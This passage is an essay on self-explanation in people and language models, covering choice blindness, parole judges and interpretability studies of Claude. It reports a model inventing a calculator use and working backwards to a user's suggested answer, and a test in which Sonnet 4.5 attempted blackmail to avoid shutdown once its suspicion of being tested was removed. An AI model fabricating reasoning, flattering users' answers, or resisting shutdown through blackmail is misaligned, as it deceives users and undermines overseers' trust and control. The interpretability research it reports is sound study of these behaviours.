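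Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but note that no experimental programme had continued its work. They connect it with their own experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something they didn't choose.

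In the first of these experiments, people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% by the end. Some justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped faces did not differ significantly from their reasons for real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

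*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that people don't notice when their choice is swapped. In each of 30 rounds, 41 people chose between two photographs on a screen, and the researchers swapped the chosen one in 8 rounds. People reported 56% of the swaps at once. When the researchers later revealed that they had swapped some pictures and asked which ones, people correctly identified 84% of the swaps. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't report. Ten people never reported a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

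This doesn't prove that people in the original experiment noticed too. Grassi and colleagues used no card trick, and they gave people five seconds to look at each picture and more chances to become suspicious. But people seem to keep their original preferences despite the deception. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces and later showed them their ratings, some of which had been changed by three points out of ten. People missed nearly 41% of the changes, but when asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one in only 3% of cases.

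So the evidence from choice blindness that people don't know what they chose is weaker than it once seemed. But choice blindness is still good evidence that people can easily give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, whether or not they realise it.

### Hungry judges and fast thinking

Edward Lee argues that people are often no easier to explain than neural networks. His main example is a study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. Judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break, and the rate fell to nearly zero by the next break. Lee is sure that the judges could have given a plausible reason for each ruling, and that none would have mentioned food.

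*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* summarises two objections raised by other researchers. The judges might have ordered the cases by difficulty, or the effect could be partly a statistical artefact if approvals take longer than refusals. Suppose an approval takes 15 minutes, a refusal takes 5, and a judge with 10 minutes left before lunch starts only a case that will fit. The last ruling before lunch will then always be a refusal, even if the judge isn't hungry. The paper studied loan decisions at a bank, where an electronic system assigned the cases, and argues that neither objection applies there. The judges are therefore a poor example for Lee to rely on, but his point doesn't depend on them, because the stocking study supports it too.

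Lee explains such cases with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and intuitive, while System 2 is slow and works through a problem step by step. Lee thinks the reasons people give for a decision match its true origin only when System 2 dominates. When System 1 dominates, the actual explanation may be that millions of neurons fired, which nobody would accept as a reason. He thinks networks are more like System 1 than System 2, though he objects when journalists report that he said networks have intuition.

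Lee also predicts that a legal right to an explanation would backfire, because companies would train machines to justify any decision. One network would receive the facts of a case and the decision, and write an argument of no more than a dozen steps. A second would try to tell its arguments from those written by people. Training the two against each other would make the arguments more and more convincing, until it became very hard to get any decision overturned. The same machine could argue for both conviction and acquittal and leave a person to choose, but Lee considers this risky too.

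His comparison is a good reason to distrust explanations that a machine produces on request, but a weaker reason to think that fast processes have no short explanation, because it rests on what people can report about themselves. Biologists have completely mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which Lee mentions, and have traced some functions, such as switching from one kind of action to another, to particular groups of neurons without relying on self-reports. Lee also reports that Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain wiring at Harvard, concluded that a complete map would reveal almost nothing about why or how a brain works. Lichtman's conclusion, like the warning from the 6502 chip, is about wiring diagrams, and it doesn't rule out explaining a brain through experiments.

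### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

If people often can't report the causes of their own decisions, it may be unfair to demand that machines do so. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard, expecting too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge's reasons concern facts and aims, not events in the judge's brain, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask a machine for the same kind of reasons.

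Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls the mistake of judging non-humans against an inflated idea of what humans can do "anthropofabulation". He argues that human minds are also black boxes, with many of the weaknesses that critics find in networks.

But a person's stated reasons can be useful even when they are a poor record of what caused a decision. Suppose a judge, perhaps influenced by hunger, refuses parole on the grounds that the prisoner has twice broken the conditions of an earlier release. Everyone in the room still understands the concepts involved and can tell what the judge ought to decide about a prisoner with a clean record. The prisoner's lawyer can ask why someone with a similar history went free last week. The judge is responsible for the ruling, and a higher court may overturn it if the reasons don't support it.

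This is a good reply to the charge of a double standard. Machines may share our words without sharing our concepts, and they don't bear responsibility for their decisions. But the reply only supports human reasons as justifications, and doesn't show that human thought has simpler causes. Researchers need to know the causes if they want to predict what a network will do in an unfamiliar situation. They can reasonably ask for a fuller explanation of a network's decisions than of a judge's, partly because a company can use one network for millions of decisions, so a single hidden fault affects them all. They also have a better chance of finding the causes in a network, because they can switch off its neurons one at a time, which they can't do with a judge's.

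### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can answer questions about its decisions, as a judge can. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

An attribution graph showed something different. The model seemed to work along two routes at once:

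1. On the rough route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Together, these features favoured 95, because it ends in 5 and is only 3 away from 92, whereas 85 is 7 away.

The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, because any number between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5. The estimate also makes carrying unnecessary, since it rules out 85, the answer someone would get if they forgot to carry the 1.

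The researchers tested the exact route by having the model fill in the year of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active here too, and when the researchers replaced it with one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998.

The model's account of its addition was partly right, since it does use something like a memorised table for 6 + 9. But the graph contains no step that carries a 1, and the researchers found the same features active when they posed the sum as a question. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training data. This is very close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human self-reports, because the model gave the explanation that anyone would give for that sum, even someone who had never seen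 inside the model.

### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have helped produce it, but reasoning that a model writes beforehand might have, because the model's output depends on the text it has already generated. Anthropic's researchers found examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku where such reasoning showed the steps the model actually took, and others where it was a plausible argument for a conclusion the model had already reached.

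When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph. They think it guessed, but can't rule out a calculation that their method missed.

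In a third case, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (With the angle in radians, it is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model kept to the correct value whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggested answer is a useful first check on written reasoning because anyone can do it without looking inside the model.

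The researchers chose these problems with a good idea of what they would find, so we can't infer from them how often written reasoning is misleading. The examples do show that it can be accurate in one case and invented in another, even when both read equally well.

### A small workspace

Models may still be able to report on some of their own processing, despite the mistaken account of addition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, found a small part of the model's activity that the model can report and also uses to reason.

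The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. We become aware of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, comment on the comparison with Claude in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The Anthropic study changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some of Claude's representations do similar jobs to those in the human workspace, and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

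To find these representations, they used the Jacobian lens, which links each token in the model's vocabulary to a direction in its activations. An activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. About 25 such directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

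Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it, and when they replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the workspace and the rest. The workspace part made up only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

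The model can report these representations, which is not very surprising because the lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model writes. The model also reasons with them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it must first identify the animal as a spider, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

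Other processing seems to bypass the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model read a question about it.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
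| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The model still wrote fluent Spanish while identifying the language as French. It evidently represented the language in more than one form, and used the workspace only when a question required naming the language or reasoning about it.

The researchers then removed the ten most active workspace directions at each token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell nearly to zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage, but its summaries, translations and sonnets got much worse. Performance on school mathematics problems fell far less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which suggests that it was using the written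 steps in place of the workspace. Written reasoning can therefore be part of the calculation rather than just an account of it, even though some of it is invented.

### Are simple accounts possible only for the workspace?

Anyone can read a list of 25 words. The workspace covers about 14 of the 25 sampled layers, so at one list per layer there are roughly 350 words per token, many of them repeated from one layer to the next. Reading them at one word per second takes about six minutes, compared with 500 years for the full arithmetic of a much smaller model.

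The words can also reveal things the model doesn't write. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as it read the scenario. When the researchers removed a set of such words from the workspace, the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its suspicion was one reason it hadn't attempted blackmail before, though clearly not the only one.

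However, the workspace mostly shows intermediate results, not how the model gets from one to the next. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order a person would write them. These results don't show whether the model added 4 and 17 by carrying a 1 or by combining an estimate with a last digit. Similarly, a person can report thinking of a spider before answering "eight", but not how their brain retrieved the number.

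The lens also produces only single tokens as output, so it favours things that are easy to name. Gurnee and colleagues consider its picture of the workspace incomplete, and warn that a model could misbehave in a well-practised way without using the workspace.

Some processing outside the workspace also has a simple explanation. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, although no character count appeared in the workspace. The count appeared only when the researchers asked for it or for something that depended on it, such as its first letter. By this test, line breaking is automatic. But Anthropic's researchers had already experimented on Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations and found that it breaks lines in a fairly simple way, by matching two curves.
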